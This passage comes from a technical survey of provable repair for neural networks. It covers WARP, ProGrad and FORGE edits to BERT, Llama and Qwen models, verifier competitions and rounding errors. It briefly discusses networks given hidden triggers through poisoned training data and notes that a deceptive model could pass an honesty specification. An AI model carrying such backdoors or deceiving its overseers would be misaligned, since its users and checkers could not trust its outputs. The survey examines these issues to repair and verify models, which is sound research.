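| General accuracy, full fine-tuning | 93.6% | 93.8% | 80.8% | 87.4% |
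| Unseen attacks, original | 22.3% | 23.2% | 37.4% | 39.3% |
| Unseen attacks, WARP | 69.0% | 64.7% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Unseen attacks, LoRA | 56.7% | 60.0% | 32.3% | 40.6% |
| Unseen attacks, full fine-tuning | 50.2% | 56.7% | 36.3% | 40.1% |

WARP needed four to six rounds and at most 77 seconds. It repaired every listed text and kept the label of every text it was meant to preserve. Full fine-tuning also repaired all the listed texts, but did worse than WARP on unseen attacks. WARP's drawdown was 6 to 7 points on SST-2 and 13 to 15 on RTE, much more than PRoViT's on vision transformers. WARP's gains on RTE are also less useful than they look, since random guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy.

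The experiments don't show that editing the earlier layer was necessary. Hsu and colleagues say that PRoViT's combination of fine-tuning and a solver doesn't transfer to text transformers, but they report no results for repairing the last layer. At rank 2, their search has the same number of unknowns as a two-label last layer has weights, although the answer depends only on the difference between the two labels' weights, which is half as many numbers.

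The number of preserved texts had a large effect. These are the results for DistilBERT on SST-2:

| Preserved texts | General accuracy | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

With two labels, an accuracy of 0.8% means that the repair reversed nearly every answer. Reversing every answer corrects a list that contains only mistakes, and it also scores well on attacks that usually fool the network. Just before the QP, the network classified 20.9% of the unseen attacks correctly, so reversing all its answers would give 79.1%, almost the same as the 79.5% in the table.

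High accuracy on attacks therefore means little unless the network still classifies ordinary texts correctly. On SST-2, the attacked texts are sentences from film reviews, but Hsu and colleagues took both the preserved texts and the general test from Yelp business reviews. The results don't rule out that the repair also reversed many correct answers on ordinary film-review sentences, the classifier's actual task. On RTE, where the preserved texts come from the task itself, the gains on unseen attacks were much smaller.

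### What WARP's theorems guarantee

The first of three theorems stated by Hsu and colleagues is that if the loop stops before its limit, every listed text has a gap of at least 1. This follows from the stopping test, which checks the real network. A returned repair can therefore be trusted, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop will find one. In a test with BERT on RTE, the QP had no solution when the change was limited to rank 1.

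The second theorem concerns the preserved texts, and its proof treats the linear approximation as exact. In the two SST-2 experiments, 2 and 14 of the 800 preserved texts kept their labels but missed the required margin of 0.3. The stopping test doesn't check the preserved texts. If it did, a returned network would provably meet both margins, though the loop might take longer or fail more often. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts WARP to text generation and edits the output layer instead, where the gap is exactly linear in the weights.

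The third theorem gives each repaired text a certified radius,

ε = gap / (2L), with L = ‖W‖·‖W_c‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. Neither ReLU nor tanh increases distances, so moving v by a distance δ moves the scores by at most L·δ. The gap can change by √2 times as much, because it is a difference of two scores, and the 2 in the formula leaves enough room for that. The label is therefore certain to stay the same for every vector within ε of v.

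These vectors are internal values that the frozen layers produce, so the certificate doesn't directly cover changes to the input's wording. It is also much weaker for BERT, with a median radius of 0.016 on SST-2 compared with 0.211 for DistilBERT. Much of this difference existed before the repair, since BERT's layer could already stretch vectors six times as much as DistilBERT's.

Hsu and colleagues moved the internal vectors in random directions and found that labels typically first changed at 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and at 250 to 400 times for BERT. They take this as evidence that the repaired networks are far more robust than the certificates show. But in 768 dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one direction, so random tests can easily miss a nearby label change that an attacker searching for the worst direction would find.

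Real attacks fell well outside the certified radii. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the median distance from an unseen attacked text to the nearest repaired one was 36.9 times the radius, and only 5 of the 1,207 texts were within 20 times the radius. Accuracy was 88% for texts at 20 to 25 times the radius and 47% for those beyond 50 times. For BERT, every unseen attack was at least 90 times the radius away. A guarantee about words would require a verifier to bound how far a changed word can move the internal vector through all the frozen attention layers. This same task limited PREPARED's experiments on BERT.

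## Repairing language models of up to three billion parameters

A generative language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last transformer layer produces a list of features h for the current position, and an output matrix W converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The score of token k is w_k·h, where w_k is row k of W. The model adds a high-scoring token to the text and repeats the process.

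As long as the preceding text and the earlier layers stay the same, h is constant. No activation function follows W, so every score is then linear in the entries of W, as in PRoViT's last-layer repairs. Two methods use this linearity to edit models with over a billion parameters, without needing the attention bounds that limited PREPARED. ProGrad, by Tao and Thakur, controls how much a score depends on each input word. FORGE, by Hsu and colleagues, controls which token scores highest.

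### Linear constraints on gradients

A network's gradient lists how fast its output changes with each input. Within a linear region of a ReLU network, the gradient is constant and equals the product of the layers' weight matrices, with zeros in the rows of inactive units. If only one layer's weights may change, this product contains a single unknown matrix, so it is linear in the unknowns. ProGrad uses APRNN's conditions to stop the ReLUs from switching and solves an LP to find the smallest weight change that satisfies linear constraints on the gradient at each listed input. Tao and Thakur prove that every solution is valid and that the running time is polynomial in the size of the edited layers.

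The earlier small network, with the weights into its hidden units as unknowns, is y = ReLU(w1·x) − ReLU(w2·x − 1). At x = 1.5 both units are active, so the gradient is w1 − w2, which is initially 0. If the gradient must be at least 0.2, lowering w2 from 1 to 0.8 achieves this and keeps the second unit active. The output at x = 1.5 also rises from 1 to 1.3, because the constraint applies only to the gradient.

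Some applications depend on a network's gradient. Tao and Thakur trained a small tanh network to imitate a function whose slope at x always lies between −x and x. After ordinary training, the network's slope fell outside these limits at 4.3% of 2,048 sample points. ProGrad removed all these violations in ten seconds, and the output error fell by a factor of more than 100. The guarantee covers only the sample points.

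### Attribution maps for Llama and Qwen

For language models, Tao and Thakur constrain integrated gradients, a common estimate of how much each input word contributes to a score. The calculation moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline x₀ to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance moved in each input:

IG(x) = (x − x₀) · (average of ∂N/∂x along the line).

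The result is an attribution map with one number per token. If only the output matrix changes, the map is linear in that matrix's entries and no ReLU conditions are needed.

The researchers edited Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters, and Qwen3-1.7B, from Alibaba's Qwen team. For each model, they collected the first 100 or 200 film-review sentences whose sentiment it misjudged but an eight-billion-parameter model from the same family judged correctly. The small model's map for the correct answer then had to match the larger model's closely. With both maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, no token's value could differ between them by more than 0.05 for 100 sentences, or 0.1 for 200.

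| Model | Sentences | Constraints met, before | Constraints met, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 25.5% | 100% | 60.55% | 60.67% | 9 min |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 38.2% | 100% | 60.55% | 59.63% | 10 min |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 26.6% | 100% | 85.89% | 88.19% | 28 min |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 35.7% | 100% | 85.89% | 88.07% | 32 min |

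Accuracy here is the share of correct answers on a separate validation set of 872 sentences, so Llama's gain in the first row is one more correct answer. Qwen's gains are about 20 more correct answers.

Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, met at most 67% of the constraints. Six of the eight models they produced had an accuracy of exactly 50.92% or 49.08%, the shares of positive and negative sentences in the validation set, so each probably gave every sentence the same answer. Tao and Thakur had selected the training settings that met the most constraints rather than those with the best accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how well fine-tuning can correct the answers. The one fine-tuned model that clearly kept working reached 89.22% accuracy, slightly better than ProGrad.

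ProGrad also enforced attribution maps in ResNet152 for 1,000 corrupted photographs. This took just under four hours and lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 77.4%. On 4,000 similar photographs, the share of constraints met rose only from 33% to 42%.

### A correct map without a correct answer

ProGrad's guarantee covers the attribution map but doesn't ensure that the model gives the correct answer. Integrated gradients normally add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, but rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 discards this information about the score. The constraints for each sentence also concern only the correct answer's score, so the wrong answer can still score higher.

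Tao and Thakur give one example of a sentence whose answer the edit corrected, but they don't report how many of the listed sentences the edited models classify correctly. Their LP also accepts linear constraints on the outputs, so a user could require the correct answer as well as the map.

The guaranteed map is an approximation too, since it averages the gradient at 25 points and uses 16-bit numbers. It's also doubtful that matching a better model's map makes a model reason better. The edit leaves every transformer layer unchanged and alters only how the last step weighs the features. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use ProGrad to tamper with a network's interpretation.

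### From toxic text to a repair target

A classifier's repair set comes with correct labels, but an open-ended prompt has no single correct continuation. FORGE solves this problem by finding one token to replace and a safe token to replace it with. Hsu and colleagues tested it on prompts that mention people of different genders, using a classifier that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. For each prompt, the steps are:

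1. Generate a continuation by greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Rate the text after each token and stop at the first point where toxicity exceeds 0.1.
2. Delete each of the last five tokens in turn. The position whose deletion lowers toxicity the most is the one to repair.
3. Try the 30 highest-scoring tokens at that position and sort them into toxic and safe ones, using the same threshold. The highest-scoring safe token becomes the target.
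4. Edit the weights so that the target outscores the leading toxic tokens.
5. Generate the continuation again. Keep the edit if toxicity has risen by no more than 0.02, and otherwise undo it.
6. Continue from the next position, with at most 15 repairs per prompt.

The toxic token doesn't have to be an offensive word, because the classifier rates the whole text up to that point. After undoing an edit, FORGE adds the token that triggered it to a list of tokens to suppress and tries again. Any editing method can perform step 4, and Hsu and colleagues built two versions.

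### A quadratic program with 8,192 unknowns

One version edits the output matrix with a QP adapted from WARP. If s is the safe target and t a toxic token, the edited matrix must satisfy

(w_s − w_t)·h ≥ 0.1 for each toxic token t.

Similar constraints preserve the model's choice of token at positions FORGE has already repaired, in both the current text and earlier ones, and on 50 neutral prompts about topics such as weather and geography. There are several hundred constraints in total.

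Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 2,048 features, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. Its output matrix therefore has about 263 million entries (128,256 × 2,048), more than a fifth of the model's parameters. Solving for all of them after every toxic token would be impractical. Like WARP, FORGE restricts the change to the form U·A, here with four columns in U, and solves only for A. This leaves 8,192 unknowns (4 × 2,048), about 32,000 times fewer. FORGE's constraints are exact, unlike WARP's, so each edit needs only one solution.

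The restriction also makes the edits less selective. At any position, A·h is a list of four numbers, which determine how the scores of all 128,256 tokens change, so FORGE generally can't lower one toxic token's score without changing many others.

It can also leave the QP without a solution. Suppose the safe token's row in U is the average of two toxic tokens' rows. Any change in the safe token's score is then the average of the changes in the two toxic scores, so if it starts below both, it can't end up above both. Hsu and colleagues report that this kind of failure never occurred in their experiments.

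### Null-space edits in the middle layers

The other version of FORGE edits feed-forward layers in the middle of the network instead of the output matrix. It adapts a method for changing facts in a language model from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). *AlphaEdit* treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps a key (the vector entering the matrix) to a value (the vector leaving it). An edit Δ leaves a stored value unchanged if Δ·k = 0 for its key k.

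AlphaEdit does this for many keys at once by computing a projection P that removes every direction spanned by the preserved keys, and applying Δ·P instead of Δ. Suppose keys have two entries and the key (1, 0) must keep its value. P then sets the first entry of any key to zero, so the edit can change only the weights that multiply the second entry. The edit can still give the key (1, 1) any new value, but it can't change the value of (3, 0).

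Fang and colleagues prove that preserved keys keep their values exactly. In practice, the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so the researchers' software treats a direction as unused if the keys' total strength in it is below 0.01. The preserved values can therefore shift a little, and the theorem doesn't cover facts outside the sample.

FORGE takes the preserved keys from a neutral collection of texts, and its edit moves the value at the repaired position towards one that favours the safe token. No constraint guarantees that the safe token becomes the most likely one, and the only check is the second round of text generation.

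*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) retested AlphaEdit on newer models. After 2,000 edits, Llama-3.2-3B preferred the new fact in 97% of cases, but its score for leaving related facts unchanged fell from 87% to 66%. After 5,000 edits, it preferred the new fact in only 48% of cases. The method worked on Llama and Qwen models but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers have a different structure.

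The decline at 5,000 edits matters less here because FORGE makes far fewer. A finding more relevant to text generation is that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when they scored well on the new facts. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or a software fault caused this.

### Bias and toxicity in five models

Hsu and colleagues repaired five models using a few dozen prompts each and tested them on 1,886 other prompts. Their bias score adds up how far each demographic group's average toxicity is from the overall average. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia. Each cell below gives the reduction in bias, the reduction in toxicity and the increase in perplexity, all in percent.

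| Model | FORGE, QP | FORGE, null space | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.3 / 70.9 / 7.4 | 94.1 / 91.4 / 3.1 | 76.8 / 67.8 / 26.5 | 92.3 / 79.9 / 407 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.0 / 75.5 / 6.9 | 77.5 / 71.6 / 0.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 / 108 | 84.4 / 69.7 / 8,188 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.9 / 90.1 / 6.3 | 77.8 / 70.5 / 0.1 | 56.8 / 58.5 / 20.6 | 87.8 / 63.7 / 3,110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.0 / 87.3 / 20.4 | 99.5 / 88.0 / 20.0 | −7.3 / 32.4 / 69.4 | 94.3 / 96.9 / 7,438 |
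| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4 / 75.9 / 11.9 | 98.7 / 93.7 / 10.5 | 20.7 / 18.8 / 188 | 96.9 / 91.9 / 29,620 |

Both versions of FORGE reduced bias and toxicity by at least 70% on all five models. Null-space edits raised perplexity less than the QP did on every model. They also reduced bias more on GPT-2 and the Llama models, while the QP reduced it more on the Qwen models.

To explain the difference, Hsu and colleagues switched off feed-forward layers one at a time and measured the drop in toxicity. The most influential layer was about two thirds of the way through Llama-3.2-1B, at the edge of the range that the null-space version edits, but close to the output in Qwen2.5-3B. Two models are too few to confirm the explanation.

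Each version of the repair raised Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity by about 3.6, or 20%, from 17.7. This is a substantial increase, nearly as large as the gap before repair between Llama-3.2-1B and the larger Llama-3.2-3B, which had a perplexity of 13.9.

The bias figures are also hard to interpret, because if toxicity falls by the same proportion for every group, the bias score falls by that proportion too. With the QP, the two reductions differ by at most about seven points, so most of the improvement in bias may reflect less toxic text overall. Null-space edits on the Llama models reduced bias more than they reduced toxicity, and left almost no difference between groups. A model that gave similar, bland continuations to every prompt would also achieve this. Perplexity on Wikipedia text wouldn't reveal such a change, and the paper reports no measure of how varied or relevant the continuations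 are.

On GPT-2, only nine of the 42 prompts needed repair, and FORGE kept 16 edits from the QP. (The paper's appendix gives 36 to 40 prompts per model, apparently counting all that passed an initial filter.) These edits reduced toxicity on the 1,886 other prompts by 71%, so their effect extends far beyond the repaired positions.

Full fine-tuning is a weak baseline here because it ran until bias stopped improving, even as the model lost its language ability. Hsu and colleagues therefore reran it on GPT-2 and stopped once perplexity had risen by about 20%. Bias fell by 82.6% and perplexity rose by 22.9%. This run removed more bias than the QP did but raised perplexity three times as much, and null-space editing did better than this run on both measures. They didn't repeat the test on the larger models.

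More selective training can also preserve a model better. The repair method IRepair mainly updates the parts of a model most responsible for a fault. Batole, who co-developed it, reports that it cut toxicity by 88.7% on three GPT-family models with 800 million to 1.6 billion parameters, while perplexity rose by 11%. IRepair's models and tests differ from FORGE's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

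FORGE's clearest advantage is with very few prompts. When Hsu and colleagues increased the number of prompts from 1 to 42 on GPT-2, the QP's bias score fell steadily, while LoRA's kept fluctuating.

### How far the certificates reach

Hsu and colleagues give both versions of FORGE a sentence-level certificate. After each edit that FORGE keeps, the toxicity of the full continuation is at most 0.02 higher than before. The certificate doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it allows toxicity to rise by up to 0.30 over 15 edits, for example from 0.15 to 0.45.

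The actual repairs on GPT-2 did much better, and all nine ended with no point in the text above the 0.1 threshold. However, FORGE checks each prompt while repairing it, and later prompts change the weights again. Regenerating all the repaired continuations with the final weights would show whether they are still below the threshold. This would be a complete check for those prompts, since greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but the paper doesn't describe doing it.

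The QP also certifies that the safe token outscores the listed toxic tokens by at least 0.1 and that the preserved tokens keep their lead over listed competitors. Both guarantees hold only for the h used in the constraints. Since h depends on everything before the position, changing a single word of the prompt produces a different h, and the proof no longer applies. The results on the 1,886 other prompts come from testing and are not guaranteed.

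A token missing from the constraints could also outscore the safe one, because the edit shifts the scores of the whole vocabulary while the QP suppresses only the leading toxic tokens among the 30 candidates considered in step 3. Regenerating the text in step 5 would reveal such a harmful change for the prompt under repair.

The certificates also assume greedy decoding. Chatbots usually sample instead, choosing each token with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. At the standard temperature of 1, a lead of 0.1 makes the safe token only e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as likely as the toxic one. If these were the only two options, the model would still choose the toxic token up to 47.5% of the time. A user could set a larger margin, but that would require a larger edit.

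Finally, the sentence-level certificate applies to the classifier's score, not to a person's judgment of toxicity. The same kind of score guides the repair and measures its success, so an edit would count as an improvement even if it led the model to write hostile text that the classifier misses.

### One matrix with two uses

Many smaller language models use the same matrix to convert input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. This saves memory, but an edit to the output matrix can also change the input vectors.

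Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card lists shared embeddings for the 1B and 3B models. According to PyTorch's documentation page *qwen2_5_1_5b_base*, Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 3B also have shared embeddings by default, and so does GPT-2. All five models in the FORGE experiments therefore have shared embeddings in their standard form. Both of ProGrad's language models do too, since *Near-Zero Token Embeddings* marks Qwen3-1.7B the same way as models known to have them.

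*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026), for example, gives Llama-3.2-3B that mark and the much larger Qwen3-32B a different one. Neither the FORGE paper nor the ProGrad paper mentions sharing.

If the matrix stays shared, the QP's certificates can fail even when the text doesn't change. Suppose a toy model has no hidden layers, so h is the vector of the preceding token, and tokens a and b have the one-number vectors 1 and 0.9. After a, token a scores 1·1 = 1 and token b scores 0.9·1 = 0.9. To put b ahead by 0.1, the QP treats h = 1 as constant and changes the vectors to 0.9 for a and 1 for b. But h is now 0.9, so b leads by only 0.9·(1 − 0.9) = 0.09, less than the required 0.1. In a real model the changed vectors pass through every transformer layer, and the error could be larger.

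The alternative is to give the model a separate output matrix before the repair. The certificates then hold for unchanged text, but Llama-3.2-1B gains 263 million parameters, an increase of 21%. Strictly speaking, the repair would also no longer preserve the architecture. PRDNN makes a similar trade-off by using a second copy of the weights.

Hsu and colleagues don't say which of the two they did. The sentence-level certificate holds either way, because it comes from running the edited model. Recomputing h after each edit and checking the margins again would make the QP's certificates reliable too, at least for the listed texts.

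This problem affects ProGrad less. Its constraints involve only the rows of the answer tokens, so the LP can leave every other row unchanged. If the matrix is shared, the edit would then change the features only for texts that contain one of those tokens, including any prompt that names the possible answers.

### The claim to be first

Hsu and colleagues describe their work on FORGE, which appeared in October 2026, as "the first to bring provable repair to generative LLMs". But a 2025 NeurIPS paper had already used ProGrad to edit two such models with proved constraints. One was an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, which FORGE also repaired. The FORGE paper doesn't cite ProGrad.

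The two methods do prove different things. Tao and Thakur used the models as sentiment classifiers and constrained the attribution map for a single answer token, whereas FORGE constrains the choice of tokens in open-ended text. FORGE also raised the size of the largest edited model from 1.7 to 3.2 billion parameters. ProGrad's earlier results are consistent with a narrower claim, that FORGE is the first provable repair of open-ended text generation.

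## What the cost and the guarantee depend on

A provable repair can take a second or several days, and the proof may cover a single output or every point of a region. The last column of the table shows whether a method always finds a repair if one exists among the changes it is allowed to make. Accuracy losses are in percentage points unless marked otherwise. Nobody has run all these methods on the same problem, so the times and losses are only roughly comparable.

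| Method | Guarantee covers | Largest network | What it edits | Time | Accuracy lost | Always finds a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier search (Goldberger and colleagues) | listed inputs | digit classifier, 119,000 parameters | one layer | days for three aircraft inputs | 3 to 10 for one watermark | yes, given enough time |
| MILP (Majd and colleagues) | listed inputs | hidden layers of 64 units | one layer | 2 to 8 min with 32 units, 6 h with 64 | at most 0.2% of safe samples | yes, given enough time |
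| ProF | all variants of listed people | small classifiers of personal data | all layers, proof from the last | 18 s | 2.3 | in every test |
| PRDNN | listed inputs, lines, planes | AlexNet, 60 million | one layer of a second weight copy | 2 to 8 min on SqueezeNet | 14 on AlexNet, 1 to 5 on SqueezeNet | yes, for that layer |
| REASSURE | linear regions of listed inputs | AlexNet, 60 million | nothing, adds patches | up to 4 h on digits | 1.8 | yes, if a constant output is allowed |
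| AdvRepair | boxes around listed images | digit classifiers | nothing, adds patches | 13 s to 21 min | 0 | no |
| APRNN | listed inputs, polytopes with few corners | VGG19, 144 million (listed inputs) | one layer and later biases, more for regions | 32 to 61 min | 0 to 2 | no |
| PREPARED | boxes in all input dimensions | image classifier, 52 million | last layers | 11 min | 0.7 | no |
| ART, SpecRepair | regions | small image classifiers | all layers | 1 min to over 1 h | 0.5 to 4 | no |
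| ProRepair | listed inputs, boxes | ResNet18 and VGG16 (listed inputs) | early layers | 1 to 21 s | 1.9 | no |
| PRoViT | listed inputs | ViT-L/32, about 300 million | last layer | under 1 h, 42 h with 400 labels | under 0.2 | yes, for that layer |
| WARP | listed texts | BERT, 110 million | second-to-last layer | up to 77 s | 6 to 15 | no |
| ProGrad | attribution maps of listed texts | Qwen3-1.7B, 1.7 billion | output matrix | 9 to 32 min | at most 0.9 | no |
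| FORGE, QP version | token choices at listed positions | Llama-3.2-3B, 3.2 billion | output matrix | one QP per edit | perplexity up 6% to 20% | no |

The largest network with proofs for listed inputs is about 60 times the size of the largest one with proofs for whole boxes of inputs. Difficulty depends on several quantities that can grow independently, not just on the number of parameters.

### Four kinds of growth

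A repair problem can be large because the network has many parameters, the repair may change many of them, the specification lists many inputs, or the specification covers a region with many dimensions.

In a classifier with 100 labels, the correct label must outscore 99 others on each image, so 500 images require 500 × 99 = 49,500 inequalities. If the last layer receives 768 features, the unknowns are its 76,900 weights and biases. Both counts stay the same whether the earlier layers have ten million parameters or ten billion.

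The number of edited parameters matters much more. An inequality on the last layer involves the weights and biases of two labels, or 1,538 parameters, so 49,500 inequalities have 76 million coefficients. In a decoupled network like PRDNN's, every weight one layer further back can affect every score. If that layer has 768 × 768 weights, the inequalities have 29 billion coefficients.

A language model's labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, so a single position in Llama-3.2-1B would need 128,255 inequalities. FORGE includes only the inequalities for a few toxic tokens, so its QP can't rule out that some other token wins. PRoViT's shortcut could rule this out with few inequalities. If an edit changed only the rows of five tokens, including the safe one, every other token's score would stay fixed. The safe token would then have to outscore the other four and the highest of the fixed scores,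 so five inequalities would cover the whole vocabulary. This works only if the model has a separate output matrix. FORGE can't use the shortcut as it stands, because its edits shift every token's score.

A linear program grows in proportion to the number of listed inputs, but each added input multiplies the number of activation patterns that a MILP may have to search. Adding inputs can also leave the problem without a solution.

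Regions are different because the proof has to account for every layer the region passes through. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that each ReLU that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others makes the bounds less precise, and the imprecision compounds from layer to layer. If every layer made the bounds 1.5 times too wide, ten layers would make them 58 times too wide, and 24 layers about 17,000 times. Freezing layers doesn't help, because the region still passes through them. This is why PREPARED needed a transformer verifier for BERT even though it edited only the last layer.

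Higher-dimensional regions are harder to handle, even for methods that don't list the corners. If twice as many of a unit's inputs vary, with weights of similar size, the range of the unit's sum doubles and its ReLU is more likely to be undecided.

### How far verifiers reach

A region repair includes a proof about the repaired network, so it can't succeed if no method can verify that network. The editing step can make the proof easier by choosing weights that give tight bounds. A network with a constant output is trivial to verify, but a useful repair has to keep most of what the original network does, and this usually keeps most of what makes the network hard to verify.

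The best public measure of verifiers is an annual competition in which the organisers run all tools on similarly priced hardware with fixed time limits. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams with 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

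Small networks with few inputs are now routine to verify. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, though some had originally taken days. Even large networks can be manageable if few inputs vary. The best tools settled 20 of 21 problems on image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The winner settled 160 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, in a set that leaves out the easiest problems.

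Konstantin Kaulen contributed a deliberately hard set of problems based on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. He gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on these networks, and 2,994 timed out. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. With changes of up to 8/255, widening it made no difference. The competition used 60 of these problems, including 36 that had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. The best tool settled 38 of the 60.

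The largest network in the competition is VGG16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel value to changing all of them. The transformers in the set that tests robustness to image changes have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B has about 16,000 times as many. Because transformers are so hard to verify, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the set, kept these ones narrow, with two or three layers, and replaced one of their standard operations. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

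### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of double-precision arithmetic that rounds down, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs for the same input.

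Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can bound the real-valued output correctly and still be wrong about the deployed network. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the proof would still concern the idealised network. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine's precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested was wrong about these networks. An attacker has to build such a network, but smaller discrepancies arise without an attack. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases over the real numbers, decreases in places in 32-bit arithmetic.

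The competition has had this problem too. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the specified limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "violation", and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output satisfies the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details.

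Rounding matters especially for repair because the smallest repair usually lies on the edge of what the specification allows. A margin helps only if it is larger than the rounding error. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a model stores its token scores in this format, the lead of 0.1 that FORGE certifies can round to a tie. For listed inputs, the remedy is to set a larger margin and check the repaired network by running it on them in the arithmetic it will use. A region has too many inputs to check this way, so its proof would have to account for rounding.

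A verifier can also contain programming errors. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool accounted for 955 of these cases, which its developer traces largely to a late bug, and the winner had one such case. A verifier with an error could approve a repair that fails on part of the region it is meant to cover. The risk is smaller when the repair covers a list of inputs, because anyone can rerun the repaired network on them.

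Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that an independent program can check, but the proof may grow exponentially with the number of units. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose splitting the proof in two. One part verifies a smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. They expect this to shorten the proofs but leave the evaluation to future work.

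### Properties without a formula

All the methods in the table require the property to be stated as conditions on numbers that the network computes. Honesty and harmlessness are hard to state this way.

Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match what it represents as true, which its output scores don't show. Existing methods could enforce that the right answer outscores the others on a list of factual questions, but this would only prove that the model is correct on those questions. A deceptive model could meet that specification, and an honest but mistaken one could fail it. A specification could refer to internal values instead, but someone would first have to establish which of them represent the model's beliefs.

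Harmlessness depends on context, since the same information about a drug overdose can help a nurse or endanger someone else. A common substitute for a definition of harmlessness is a classifier that rates text, as in FORGE, but any theorem is then about the classifier's score. The set of inputs is also hard to cover. Llama's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is far too many to list, and they don't fill a box that a verifier could treat as a region.

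The competition's safeNLP problems show how much of a language property remains once it is written as a specification. One of the two safeNLP data sets concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is human, since European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the problems, rewrote each question in several ways, changing characters, words or the whole sentence. A language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all versions of one question, and a network with 128 hidden units must classify every point in the box as a question of this kind.

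Verifiers can solve such problems because the network has only about 4,000 parameters. The proof shows that the network recognises the question anywhere in the box. It doesn't cover the much larger model that produced the numbers, and a new wording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't show that the chatbot then answers truthfully. Casadio and colleagues suggest using verified networks as filters in front of larger systems, where this narrower guarantee could still be useful.

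### Testing in place of proof

Even an exact rule may exist only in a written document, which a solver can't use until someone turns it into code. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested whether a language model could work from the document itself. The networks in the study decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or needs a physicist's attention. One of the written protocol's four rules sends a request to a physicist if it refers to an anatomical structure missing from the patient's data.

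The flaws were planted through the training data. For some networks, one rule applied in that data only when another did too, so the network never learned it separately. Other networks learned a dose threshold that was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose, or a hidden trigger that switched off a rule. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the protocol and the weights but no data, and it could not run code. It had to describe any fault and return new values for as few weights as possible.

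It identified the fault in 16 of 18 flawed networks, and its edits removed all 16 faults. Each network had 433 parameters, and the edits changed a median of three. On about 420,000 test requests, 14 of the 16 repairs left every previously correct decision unchanged. The researchers then tested each repair on about 20 million more requests. Twelve repairs introduced no errors and two introduced one each. The other two, both repairs of the shifted threshold, unnecessarily sent 3 and 38 requests per million to a physicist.

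Finding no failures in a large sample gives a statistical bound. If a repair breaks a fraction p of requests, the probability that n independent requests include no broken one is

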